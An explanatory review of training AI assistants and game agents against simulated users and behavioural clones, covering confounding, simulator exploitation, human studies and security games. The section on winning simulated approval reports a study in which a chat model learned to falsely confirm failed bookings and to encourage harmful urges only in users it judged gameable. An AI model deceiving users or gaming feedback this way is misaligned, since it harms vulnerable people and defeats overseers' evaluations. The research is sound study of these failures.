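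However, the theorem compares the clone with the person in the same environment, and a chatbot user's environment is the assistant. It therefore supports using a clone to reproduce long conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a newly trained assistant, which is a different environment.

### Records that mix up cause and circumstance

More data from the same source helps with chance errors and gaps in coverage, but not with confounding, where something missing from the records influenced both what the policy did and how people behaved.

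In an invented example, a phone company has 100 loyal customers and 100 who are wavering. Its sales staff can tell from phone calls which customers are wavering, but the company's records don't include that judgement. The staff make most of their retention offers to the customers who seem likely to leave.

| | With an offer | Without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 10 people, 95% stay | 90 people, 90% stay |
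| Wavering customers | 90 people, 60% stay | 10 people, 40% stay |
| What the records show | 63.5% stay | 85% stay |

An offer makes a loyal customer 5 percentage points more likely to stay and a wavering one 20 points more likely. But most customers who get offers are already thinking of leaving, so a clone that can't see customer type wrongly learns that offers drive people away.

Optimizing against this clone leads the company to stop all offers, because the clone predicts a retention rate of 85% with no offers and 63.5% if everyone gets one. The real rates are 65% with no offers (the average of 90% and 40%) and 77.5% if everyone gets one. Stopping all offers is also worse than what the staff were doing, which achieved 74%.

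The usual check on a simulator, testing it on records the company has set aside, won't catch the mistake. The clone predicts those records correctly because the staff chose whom to call in the same way throughout. More records of this kind would only make the clone more confident in the wrong answer.

Here, the relation broke down because it described the staff's choices as well as the customers', and the new policy replaced the staff's choices. The customers did not change, which distinguishes this failure from the Lucas critique. The two are easy to confuse because in both, a relation that was stable under the old policy breaks down under the new one. Adding customer type to the records would repair the clone, but no extra detail about customers would have repaired the shop's.

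Chatbot logs are less prone to this problem than sales records. If an assistant chooses its reply using only the text of the conversation, a simulator that reads the same text can account for everything that influenced the reply. The problem returns if the assistant also used something the logs omit, such as a user's stored preferences, or if people with harder tasks chose a different model.

### Winning the simulated user's approval

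When a simulator also judges the policy, optimization has another way to raise the score. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how simulated users tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, which can lead training to maximize the simulator's approval instead of task success.

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model supplied the users' feedback, and training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

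In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement, so the assistant learned to encourage them.

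Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users rate harmful encouragement badly. Only 2% remained "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. In standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this assistant scored the same as the model before training.

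Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant began talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues tested no real users, and they acknowledge that their simulated feedback is plausible only for a minority of people in some settings. They cite a concurrent user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, though in a setting with lower stakes.

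Much of what the assistant learned may not be simulator exploitation. A false booking confirmation would probably please a real customer too, at first. If J counts thumbs-up ratings, the policy could transfer to real customers with no shortfall. The mistake would then be the choice of J, and a more accurate simulator would only help the assistant learn to deceive real people. If J is instead what the ratings are supposed to measure, the simulated user's approval of the lie is a simulator error.

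Some later projects no longer let the simulated user decide the reward. Suh and colleagues had separate judges who knew the user's goal do the scoring, and Baidu's LOGIGEN project replaced judges with an exact check on the result. An agent trained with an exact check can't raise its reward by flattering whoever scores it, but it can still exploit how the simulated user talks.

### A user who always gives the same answer

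*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to handle customer-service requests by making changes in a database. The reward depended on how close the database came to the correct final state, with penalties for breaking the company's rules. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, working from a task description that the agent couldn't see.

Zeng and colleagues suspected that agents might learn tricks specific to this simulated user, such as phrasings that reliably got it to give extra hints. They trained two agents from the same starting model, Qwen-32B, but set the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words, to 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. The simulated user was almost deterministic at 0.1 and much more varied at 1.0.

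The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster and earned more reward in training. But when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the user in tests on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, that agent's score on the retail tasks rose until about step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. With GPT-4.1, the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent.

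A simulator is easier to exploit when its responses vary little, because a trick that works once will work nearly every time. Suppose asking a customer to "confirm all details" makes a simulated user recite the whole order, including an item that real customers often forget to mention. At a low temperature, this happens in nearly every practice conversation, so the agent doesn't learn to handle an incomplete answer. If the simulated user sometimes forgets the item, relying on the phrase fails often enough that the agent learns to ask about the item directly.

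Two simulators can give the same agent different scores even if it hasn't exploited either one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points, though the agent had been trained with neither. A gap between the DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 scores in the LOGIGEN experiment would therefore be weak evidence of exploitation by itself. It is better evidence that the gap widened during training, as one score fell and the other held steady. The curves don't show which phrases or habits caused this.

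The experiment compared two temperatures, and no people took part. GPT-4.1 is only another simulator, so an agent could do well with both models by relying on faults they share. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones, the simulated customers gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. The two models may well share these faults, which would let an agent do just as well without ever asking for missing details or noticing a customer's annoyance.

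Even LOGIGEN's main result comes from a test with the simulator used in training. Its best agent succeeded on 79.5% of the τ²-bench tasks with that simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the user, while many of the rival agents faced GPT-4.1. The agent trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, so the figure may well be similar with other users, but the test doesn't show that. In the WildChat experiment, Suh and colleagues tested with people and found that the reward an assistant had gained with a predictable role-playing user didn't carry over to them.

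### Telling these failures from a change in people

When a policy does poorly with real people, its designer needs to know whether the simulator was wrong from the start or people have adapted. If people have adapted, fitting the same kind of clone to newer records may help. At the phone company, though, refitting would repeat the mistake if the staff still chose whom to call.

Simulator error appears in the first conversation, while people usually change their behaviour in response to a policy later, so timing helps tell the two apart. A designer can also find evidence of some simulator errors before release, when people have had nothing to respond to.

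| Cause of the shortfall | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| A lucky winner | The chosen policy's score drops in fresh simulated runs, or on a simulator fitted to a separate half of the records |
| Unfamiliar situations | First-time users produce the shortfall, mainly in situations that are rare in the records, and the simulator remains accurate in common ones |
| Confounded records | With the old policy still in force, assigning its usual actions at random to a few people gives different results from the records |
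| Tricks specific to one simulator | During training, the score holds or rises with that simulator and falls with other simulators or with newly recruited people |
| Behavioural response | The simulator is accurate for newcomers, but people with experience of the policy respond differently to the same situation |

The random test would take the phone company a few days. About 77.5% of customers chosen at random to receive an offer would stay, compared with 65% of the others. In the company's records, 63.5% of customers who received an offer stayed, compared with 85% of those who didn't. Since the company hasn't announced or changed anything else, customers have no new policy to adapt to, and the reversal must come from how the staff chose whom to call.

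Testing the policy on a second simulator is a weaker check. If both simulators were trained on the same logs, they have the same gaps and confounding, so their agreement shows only that the score wasn't due to luck or to errors specific to one model.

Checking the simulator on the old policy is useful but also limited. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a lower bound on what a change of policy will achieve:

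real improvement ≥ simulated improvement − error for the new policy − error for the old policy

In the invented example of the assistant that asks questions first, the new assistant scored 80 on the simulator and 68 with people used to the old one. Suppose the old assistant scores 57 on the simulator and 55 in the records. The simulated improvement is then 23 points, and the simulator's error is 12 points for the new assistant and 2 for the old one. Under the bound, the real improvement must be at least 9 points, and it is 13. Before release, the designer can calculate only the error for the old assistant, which is almost no help in estimating the error for the new one.

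Newcomers aren't always a reliable comparison either. Some may be a different kind of customer, like the bargain hunters attracted by the permanent discount, and others arrive with expectations from friends or the news. To separate simulator error from behavioural response, the designer can invite a random sample of existing users to try the new policy without advance notice, record their first responses, and follow them for several weeks. A shortfall on the first day is simulator error, and any further loss relative to a similar group still using the old policy is behavioural response.

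## How do AI assistants trained with simulated users perform with real users?

For the WildChat experiment, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. People later preferred the copy trained with a behavioural clone to the untrained original, but had no preference between the original and a copy trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator. Both copies had improved by at least 20 points out of 100 when tested with the simulator used to train them.

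### What 283 people preferred

All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same language model, and every copy had the same judges, scoring instructions and learning algorithm. The basic role-player made up all the user's messages, including the first, from a summary of the user's goal. A second role-player began with a real opening message from WildChat and made up the rest. A third did the same while playing a randomly chosen character, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The clone also began with a real opening message, then continued as it had learned to from real users' messages.

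The human study included only the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the clone. Suh and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and had them work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one, explained why, and continued the conversation from that reply. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

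Counting a tie as half a win, the clone-trained assistant won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the role-player-trained one (53.4% to 61.1%). The role-player-trained assistant won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one (46.5% to 54.9%), which is close to chance. Participants often described the clone-trained assistant's writing as personal and natural, and the role-player-trained assistant's as stiff and heavy on bullet points. The clone-trained assistant tended to lose when people wanted something short or in an exact format.

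In this case, some of the improvement that a policy made against a behavioural clone carried over to real people. The clone had learned from people's conversations with other assistants, but it was still close enough to real users for this to happen. Another policy improved by a similar amount against a role-player that had not been trained on real users, but people noticed no improvement.

The study provides little evidence about how people change their behaviour in response to an assistant. Each session took about 40 minutes, so participants had no time to build habits around an assistant or learn what they could leave out of a request. In the notation used earlier, the study roughly measured J(π,H0) and did not measure J(π,Hπ). The assistants tested were also small, with 3 billion parameters. A larger assistant might gain less from practice, or might be better at finding the clone's mistakes.

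Each conversation in the study continued from the preferred reply, so neither assistant steered a whole conversation. An assistant that asked a useful question early could lose that turn and never get to use the answer. The human comparison can't isolate the effect of cloned replies, because the basic role-player also differed from the clone in its invented openings.

A role-playing simulator can still produce an assistant that people like better. *CollabLLM* trained its assistant with one, and that assistant raised people's satisfaction. Suh and colleagues borrowed that project's simulator instructions, scoring instructions and study design. But the two projects started from different models and trained them differently, and one result comes from satisfaction ratings while the other comes from choices between two replies. These differences may explain the conflicting results, though neither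 study shows which of them mattered.

### Separating the opening message from the replies

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. Each assistant read a real conversation up to the user's latest message and wrote the next reply. Three language models that had not been used in training, rather than people, then checked the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

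| Trained with | Requirements satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against it with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player with real openings and characters | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Clone | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
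| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | Not tested |

The role-player with real openings is the fairest comparison for the clone, because the two differ only in how they produce the user's later messages. The assistant trained with the clone beat the one trained with this role-player 60.0% of the time, so its advantage doesn't come from the openings alone. Its lead over the assistant trained with the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming. This fits the explanation that practice with a realistic user teaches an assistant to accommodate what someone wants, which helps less when a problem has one right answer.

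Each of these assistants came from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between runs, which can be considerable. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent three times with identical settings and got success rates up to 6.1 points apart. Reassuringly, Suh and colleagues found the same ordering on WildBench when they repeated their training with an assistant half the size.

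The last row of the table raises the question of whether the simulator was needed at all. Suh and colleagues trained that assistant by taking real conversations, having it write one reply at each point, and using the judges' scores of those replies as the reward. It tied with the clone-trained assistant on WildBench, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. The benchmark suits this method, since both consist of writing one reply to a real conversation. The clone-trained assistant did better in longer simulated conversations, but people never compared the two. The human study therefore shows that training with a clone works better than training with a basic role-player, but not that it works better than training directly on the conversations used to build the clone.

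A larger simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator was a clone. An assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter clone won 56.8% of comparisons with one trained with a 14-billion-parameter clone, though going from 7 to 14 billion made no detectable difference. The larger clones also predicted held-out user messages more accurately. When Suh and colleagues gave the third role-player a newer and more capable 32-billion-parameter model, the resulting assistant won 52.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the previous version, which is within the margin of error of an even split. They suggest that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluent messages, but not more human ones.

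### Testing with a different simulated user

Cross-simulator evaluation tests an assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training, to check whether its advantage persists. In the LOGIGEN experiment, this method showed that an agent had adapted to one predictable user. The WildChat experiment is more informative about the method because Suh and colleagues also had human results for comparison.

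The second clone in the table is the one they had reserved for testing, fitted mostly to conversations with newer assistants. The figures are average scores out of 100:

| Trained with | Tested with the basic role-player | Tested with the first clone | Tested with the second clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings and characters | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
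| Clone | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with a clone gained about as much with the second clone as with the one it was trained with, and nearly as much with the basic role-player. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points with that role-player but only 12 with either clone. A developer who tested both assistants only with the basic role-player would have found them practically equal.

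The ordering agrees with what people preferred, but the size of the gains doesn't, since people saw no improvement where tests with two clones showed a 12-point gain. This is possibly because the scores came from the kind of judging used in training, so an assistant that had learned to score well with the judges would keep that advantage with any simulated user. The two clones also share a base model and draw on users of the same website. If a policy does worse with an unfamiliar simulator, that is a good reason to distrust it, but a good result isn't enough to predict that people will like it.

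The difference between training simulators became clearer in longer conversations. Suh and colleagues compared the clone-trained assistant with the one trained with a role-player that had used real openings. When the clone played the user, both assistants' scores fell at later turns, and the role-player-trained assistant's score fell more. Both scores stayed roughly flat when the role-player played the user. In the human study, the clone-trained assistant's win rate also tended to rise as conversations went on, but the margins of error at each turn were wide.

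Phan and colleagues tested agents trained with MIMESIS, a simulator whose own training went beyond cloning, only with cross-simulator evaluation. MIMESIS first learned from 21.2 million examples to predict people's messages. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for showing 13 habits of real users at suitable moments, such as judging an answer by a standard they had never mentioned or adding requirements late.

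One agent was trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. Both were then tested in eight task environments with nine other simulators. The MIMESIS-trained agent averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for the other, and scored higher with all nine simulators. Some of the nine were also trained to imitate people, so they may behave like MIMESIS. That can't explain the whole result, because the agent also scored higher with general models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. But neither agent was tested with real people, and the WildChat results show that even a consistent gain across simulators may not carry over to them.

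The results can also depend on when training stops. In a preliminary experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a smaller simulator and another with a larger one from the same family. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with. After eight passes, the ordering had reversed.

### Whether a clone stays realistic with a new assistant

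Suh and colleagues warn that the clone may become less realistic as training changes the new assistant, because the clone learned from conversations with older assistants. During training, the clone also sometimes repeated its previous message, so the program had to detect this and generate another.

Several features of the experiment kept the risk of simulator exploitation small. The practice conversations were short and began with real messages. Training ran for only about 300 steps, and Suh and colleagues kept the version of the assistant from when its score began to level off. The results with real users show that exploitation hadn't cancelled the benefit of training by then, but they don't show what would have happened after another 3,000 steps.

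Each practice conversation could start partway through a real one and simulate only the next few turns, which would give the clone's mistakes less time to build up. But Suh and colleagues point out that an assistant that sees only one or two simulated replies may never learn that a clarifying question can help several turns later. They also suggest retraining the clone on fresh conversations with the new assistant.

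*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a Google project, directly tested whether a simulator still works with an assistant unlike the one in its training data. The paper describes more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling them, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a helpful assistant or to one designed to misread keywords and return poor search results. Participants later reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

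The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the helpful assistant and had them talk to the bad one. A simulator given only instructions stayed polite and patient. A clone trained on the conversations expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as real shoppers had. A third simulator, a general model given examples of similar human conversations at each turn, did the same.

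This is encouraging for clones, since the logging policy's data as a whole didn't show people's annoyance with a poor assistant, yet the clone apparently learned it from that data. Even a helpful assistant sometimes makes bad suggestions, and the clone could have learned from how people reacted to them. However, the researchers chose the bad assistant without looking for the clone's weaknesses, whereas optimization tends to find them. The shoppers also didn't come back after learning what to expect. People supplied the reference conversations here, but Meshi and Goldman leave it to future work to train an assistant on such simulators and test it with real users.

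A separate program trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones identified nearly all the simulated ones, including the clone's. Signs that the clone was artificial included flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking. So a simulator can be easy to detect and still respond to a new assistant in roughly the right direction.

### Scoring a simulator's resemblance to people

It would be much cheaper to choose a simulator by comparing its messages with people's than by training an assistant and running a human study. Zhou and colleagues built the most extensive comparison of this kind from their study of real and simulated customers. Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour, namely writing style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles clarification, and how the customer reacts to trouble. For each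 measured habit, if M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. A fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at different levels of task difficulty, and the last compares the ratings those customers gave the agent.

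The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people doing the same tasks scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative. A simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message, while a person would ask for help with a return. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to politely try another approach.

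These habits made the agent's job easier. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% of the time with the most accommodating simulators. Phan and colleagues also reported 63.6% for real customers but found a larger gap. Their agent ran on GPT-5.5, while the agent in the earlier study ran on GPT-5.2. If they took the human figure from that study, part of their larger gap comes from a better agent rather than easier simulated customers.

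Better general models were not reliably better simulators, and instructions didn't easily fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Models fine-tuned to imitate users did poorly on this index, which seems to contradict the WildChat experiment. UserLM-8B, from *Flipping the Dialogue*, was trained on WildChat users' messages much as the clone was, and it scored only 62.0. The agent also succeeded less often with these fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the complex instructions that define a customer's task, not to more realistic behaviour. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and its messages contained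 nearly twice as many names and numbers as people's did. But its reactions to trouble were the third most human-like of the sixteen simulators in the main comparison.

The difference in domain probably explains most of the conflict. WildChat users pursue their own goals in open conversation, and a short summary is enough to guide a clone of them. A simulated customer has to follow a detailed script, which Suh and colleagues expect a WildChat clone to struggle with. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so the reference behaviour isn't quite that of customers with their own money at stake. No study has both scored the two kinds of simulator on this index and tested the assistants trained with them on real people in the same domain.

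Later results suggest that fine-tuning itself isn't the problem. Phan and colleagues used a version of the index without the ratings component. MIMESIS scored 80.2 and Osim-8B, another simulator trained on human conversations, scored 80.4, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. MIMESIS and Osim-8B both had much broader training than a WildChat clone. Of the simulators tested, MIMESIS also gave agent success rates closest to those with people, although it is again unclear which agent produced the human figures.

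A high index is weak evidence that a simulator will train a good assistant. The index compares average habits, so a simulator could complain as often as people do but at the wrong moments. The human data also comes from conversations with a single agent, and optimization will produce a different agent. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of resemblance with how well the resulting assistants did on WildBench. Resemblance in meaning, message length and when conversations ended roughly tracked the assistants' quality, but resemblance in average word length and capitalization did not. The clone and the role-players differed most in ending conversations, which the role-players almost never did. With only eight simulators, some of these patterns may be due to chance.

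An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks from τ-bench. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Speakers of African American Vernacular English also had lower success rates with the agent than speakers of Standard American English. The simulators underestimated success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The study compared ways of evaluating existing agents and didn't train any with simulated users. An agent trained with these simulators would see fewer failures on moderately difficult tasks than it would with real customers, so it would have less to learn from.

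### Making the simulated user more difficult

The WildChat experiment gives little support to the idea of fixing overly easy simulated users by making them harder. Adding impatient and careless characters to the role-player with real openings produced an assistant that won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error. Replacing invented openings with real ones had made a clearer difference, with a win rate of 55.2%.

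In a more controlled test, Bao and colleagues had a cooperative simulated customer write complete replies, then replaced each sentence with a marker reading "inaudible" with a fixed probability. This changed what reached the agent but not the customer's goals or knowledge. When each sentence had a 40% chance of being lost, the success rate of an agent trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on the τ²-bench retail tasks. An agent trained with the same losses succeeded 39.2% of the time. On a second benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings, the two kinds of training performed about equally under those conditions, at 74.6% and 74.8%.

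Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often on the booking tasks, but its success rate hardly changed. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent could not tell which requirement was still open. They then had it keep a hidden note of what the task needed and what was missing, and changed the learning algorithm to compare turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. With these changes, the smaller of their two agents succeeded in 76.8% of booking tasks after training with incomplete replies, compared with 72.0% under the standard algorithm. When it was trained only with complete replies and then given replies with missing sentences, it succeeded in 72.9%, about the same as the standard algorithm achieved after training with incomplete replies.

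These results show that a more difficult simulated user isn't necessarily better for training, and that some failures blamed on the simulator come from the learning algorithm. However, all the testing used simulated users, and removing random sentences poorly imitates how people leave things out, because a real customer who forgets to mention a travel date leaves no marker where the date should have been.

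## Do agents trained on cloned partners and opponents succeed with human players?

Games show more clearly than conversations whether training against a model of people transfers to real people. Scoring a game requires no judge, and one person can play the same agent dozens of times, which gives them a chance to learn its habits. They can use that knowledge to beat the agent in a competitive game, and can usually use it to help the agent do better in a cooperative one.

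### A cloned partner in the kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both earn the same reward for each soup. The experiment used five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither can serve a soup alone.

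At the time, the strongest game-playing agents learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works well when one player's gain is the other's loss, because an agent prepared for a perfect opponent can only benefit from a human's mistakes. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Self-play agents also develop rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the human filled the bottom one.

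To give an agent a more humanlike partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games of people playing together in each kitchen. They fitted two behavioural clones to separate halves of the data. They trained the agent with one clone and used the other as a stand-in for people in tests. When paired with the stand-in, the clone-trained agent did far better than agents trained by self-play.

They then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one agent, trained with a clone, by self-play, or in a population of agents that learned together. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as its best rival in the other two. Overall, it scored higher than each rival by a statistically significant margin, and in some cases it and a human partner outscored two humans playing together.

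The lead was smaller with people than with the stand-in clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents. In the cramped kitchen, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route, even if the human was blocking it. People could learn to keep out of the way, but the clone couldn't. If this explanation is right, people's adaptation helped the self-play agents, and testing with a clone made those agents look worse than they were.

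### Varied partners without human data

A clone might help mainly because it plays more erratically than a self-play agent, which exposes the agent in training to more situations. Its resemblance to people might matter little. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, but a later experiment made it more plausible.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately so that each could develop its own habits. They saved a copy of each agent from the beginning, middle and end of its training, giving them 96 partners ranging from novices to experts. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96.

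In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. The agent trained with the varied partners delivered significantly more soups than the clone-trained agent and all the others, and people preferred it to each of them. When Strouse and colleagues removed the less skilled partners from the training pool, leaving only fully trained experts, the agent's deliveries with a cloned human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and it also did significantly worse with real people.

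Practice with novices probably helped because people spent much of each game standing still. An agent that has only worked with experts isn't used to a partner who stands still. Participants noticed the difference, and one wrote that some agents moved around them while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

The experiment doesn't show that training with varied artificial partners works better than training with a good clone. Strouse and colleagues fitted their clone to half the data from five games per kitchen, which was less data than Carroll and colleagues had used. People also changed partners often, so they had little time to learn any one agent's habits.

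A later paper, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), shows a more basic limit. It describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless, because it had only been trained with partners that pursued the highest score. The paper's remedy is to include partners with varied preferences, even ones that lower the score.

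*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people on one kitchen layout, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

*AssistanceZero* (2025) studies assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Earlier studies mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, but this one uses around 10⁴⁰⁰. A designer can't supply a training partner for each, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. In a study with human players, the trained assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to build structures in Minecraft.

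Human data also helps when a game depends on conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. An agent trained with a clone can learn human conventions, but it may stop following them if it trains only to score well with that clone.

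Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a Hanabi agent to score well with a model of human players while keeping its own play similar to theirs. The agent did better with a varied group of people than human experts did. In another experiment, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained only to get the best score with a cloned partner, and the first agent did better. However, it also had a better human model and planned ahead during games, so the comparison doesn't show how much keeping its play similar to human play contributed.

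Researchers still use clones to test Hanabi agents because human studies are expensive. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) scores agents by pairing them with artificial players built from a large collection of human games. According to the paper, these players still need to be validated in games between people and AI.

### Guarding gates against a model of attackers

A wrong model of people can make an agent clumsy with a partner or lead it to leave the wrong target unguarded against an attacker. Researchers have studied the problem of attackers with security games, in which a defender sets the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks one target. The best-known experiments used three guards and eight gates, with the gates modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport.

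If gate t has a guard with probability xₜ, and the attacker receives Rₜ for hitting an unguarded gate and Pₜ (a negative number) for hitting a guarded one, then the gate's expected value to the attacker is

Uₜ = xₜPₜ + (1 − xₜ)Rₜ

A perfectly calculating attacker always picks the gate with the highest value. The quantal response model assumes that people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

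probability of attacking gate t = exp(λUₜ) / Σₛ exp(λUₛ)

When λ is 0, the attacker picks a gate at random, and as λ increases, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best one. At 0.76, which researchers had estimated from earlier experiments, a gate worth one point more than another attracts about 2.1 times as many attacks. This is a simple structural model because it gives attackers a goal and recomputes their choices whenever the defender moves the guards.

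Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared two defences. One was the best strategy against attackers who follow the quantal response model. The other was a robust strategy that doesn't try to predict mistakes but limits the damage they can do:

defender's extra loss from a mistake ≤ β × attacker's own loss from it

Pita and colleagues set β to 1. Suppose the best gate is worth 2 points to the attacker and another gate is worth 1.5. If the defender expects to lose 1 point when the attacker chooses the best gate, the defender may lose at most 1.5 points when the attacker chooses the other. A small mistake by the attacker can therefore add only a little to the defender's loss.

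In total, 363 people played 8,823 games as attackers, with extra pay for points won. The robust defence did significantly better in 42 of 100 new sets of rewards and penalties, and the model-based defence did significantly better in 6. The distribution of attacks differed significantly from the quantal response prediction in 83 of the 100 sets.

Pita and colleagues attribute the result to the model-based defence taking protection away from gates that the model predicts few people will attack, so it can lose heavily if many people attack them. This is an example of simulator exploitation, because optimization concentrates the defender's risk where the model underestimates attacks. Even in the 17 sets where the data didn't contradict the model, the model-based defence won only three times and the robust one twice.

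Fitting the original model to more data did not make its defence better than the robust one. Pita and colleagues chose 15 of the 42 sets that the robust defence had won and re-estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although λ is supposed to describe the attackers and not the rewards on offer. When 41 people played against the updated defences, the robust one was still significantly better in eight sets and the model-based one in none.

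Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed this result by changing the model. They kept the formula for mistakes but replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard and the attacker's own reward and penalty:

Ûₜ = −9.85xₜ + 0.37Rₜ + 0.15Pₜ

With these weights and λ set to 1, a 10-point rise in the chance of meeting a guard cuts a gate's odds of attack, relative to another gate, by more than 60%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may follow a simple rule like this instead of multiplying probabilities by rewards. They estimated the weights from only 33 people playing ten games each, but the revised model's predictions were consistent with the attacks in 51% of test sets, compared with 8% for the original model.

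In a further study of 547 people, they compared defences based on the revised model with the robust defence. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins in these and the earlier results combined.

| Attackers and game | Reward sets | Model-based defence won | Robust defence won | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates, original model | 100 | 6 | 42 | 52 |
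| Online workers, 8 gates, revised model | 22 | 13 | 1 | 8 |
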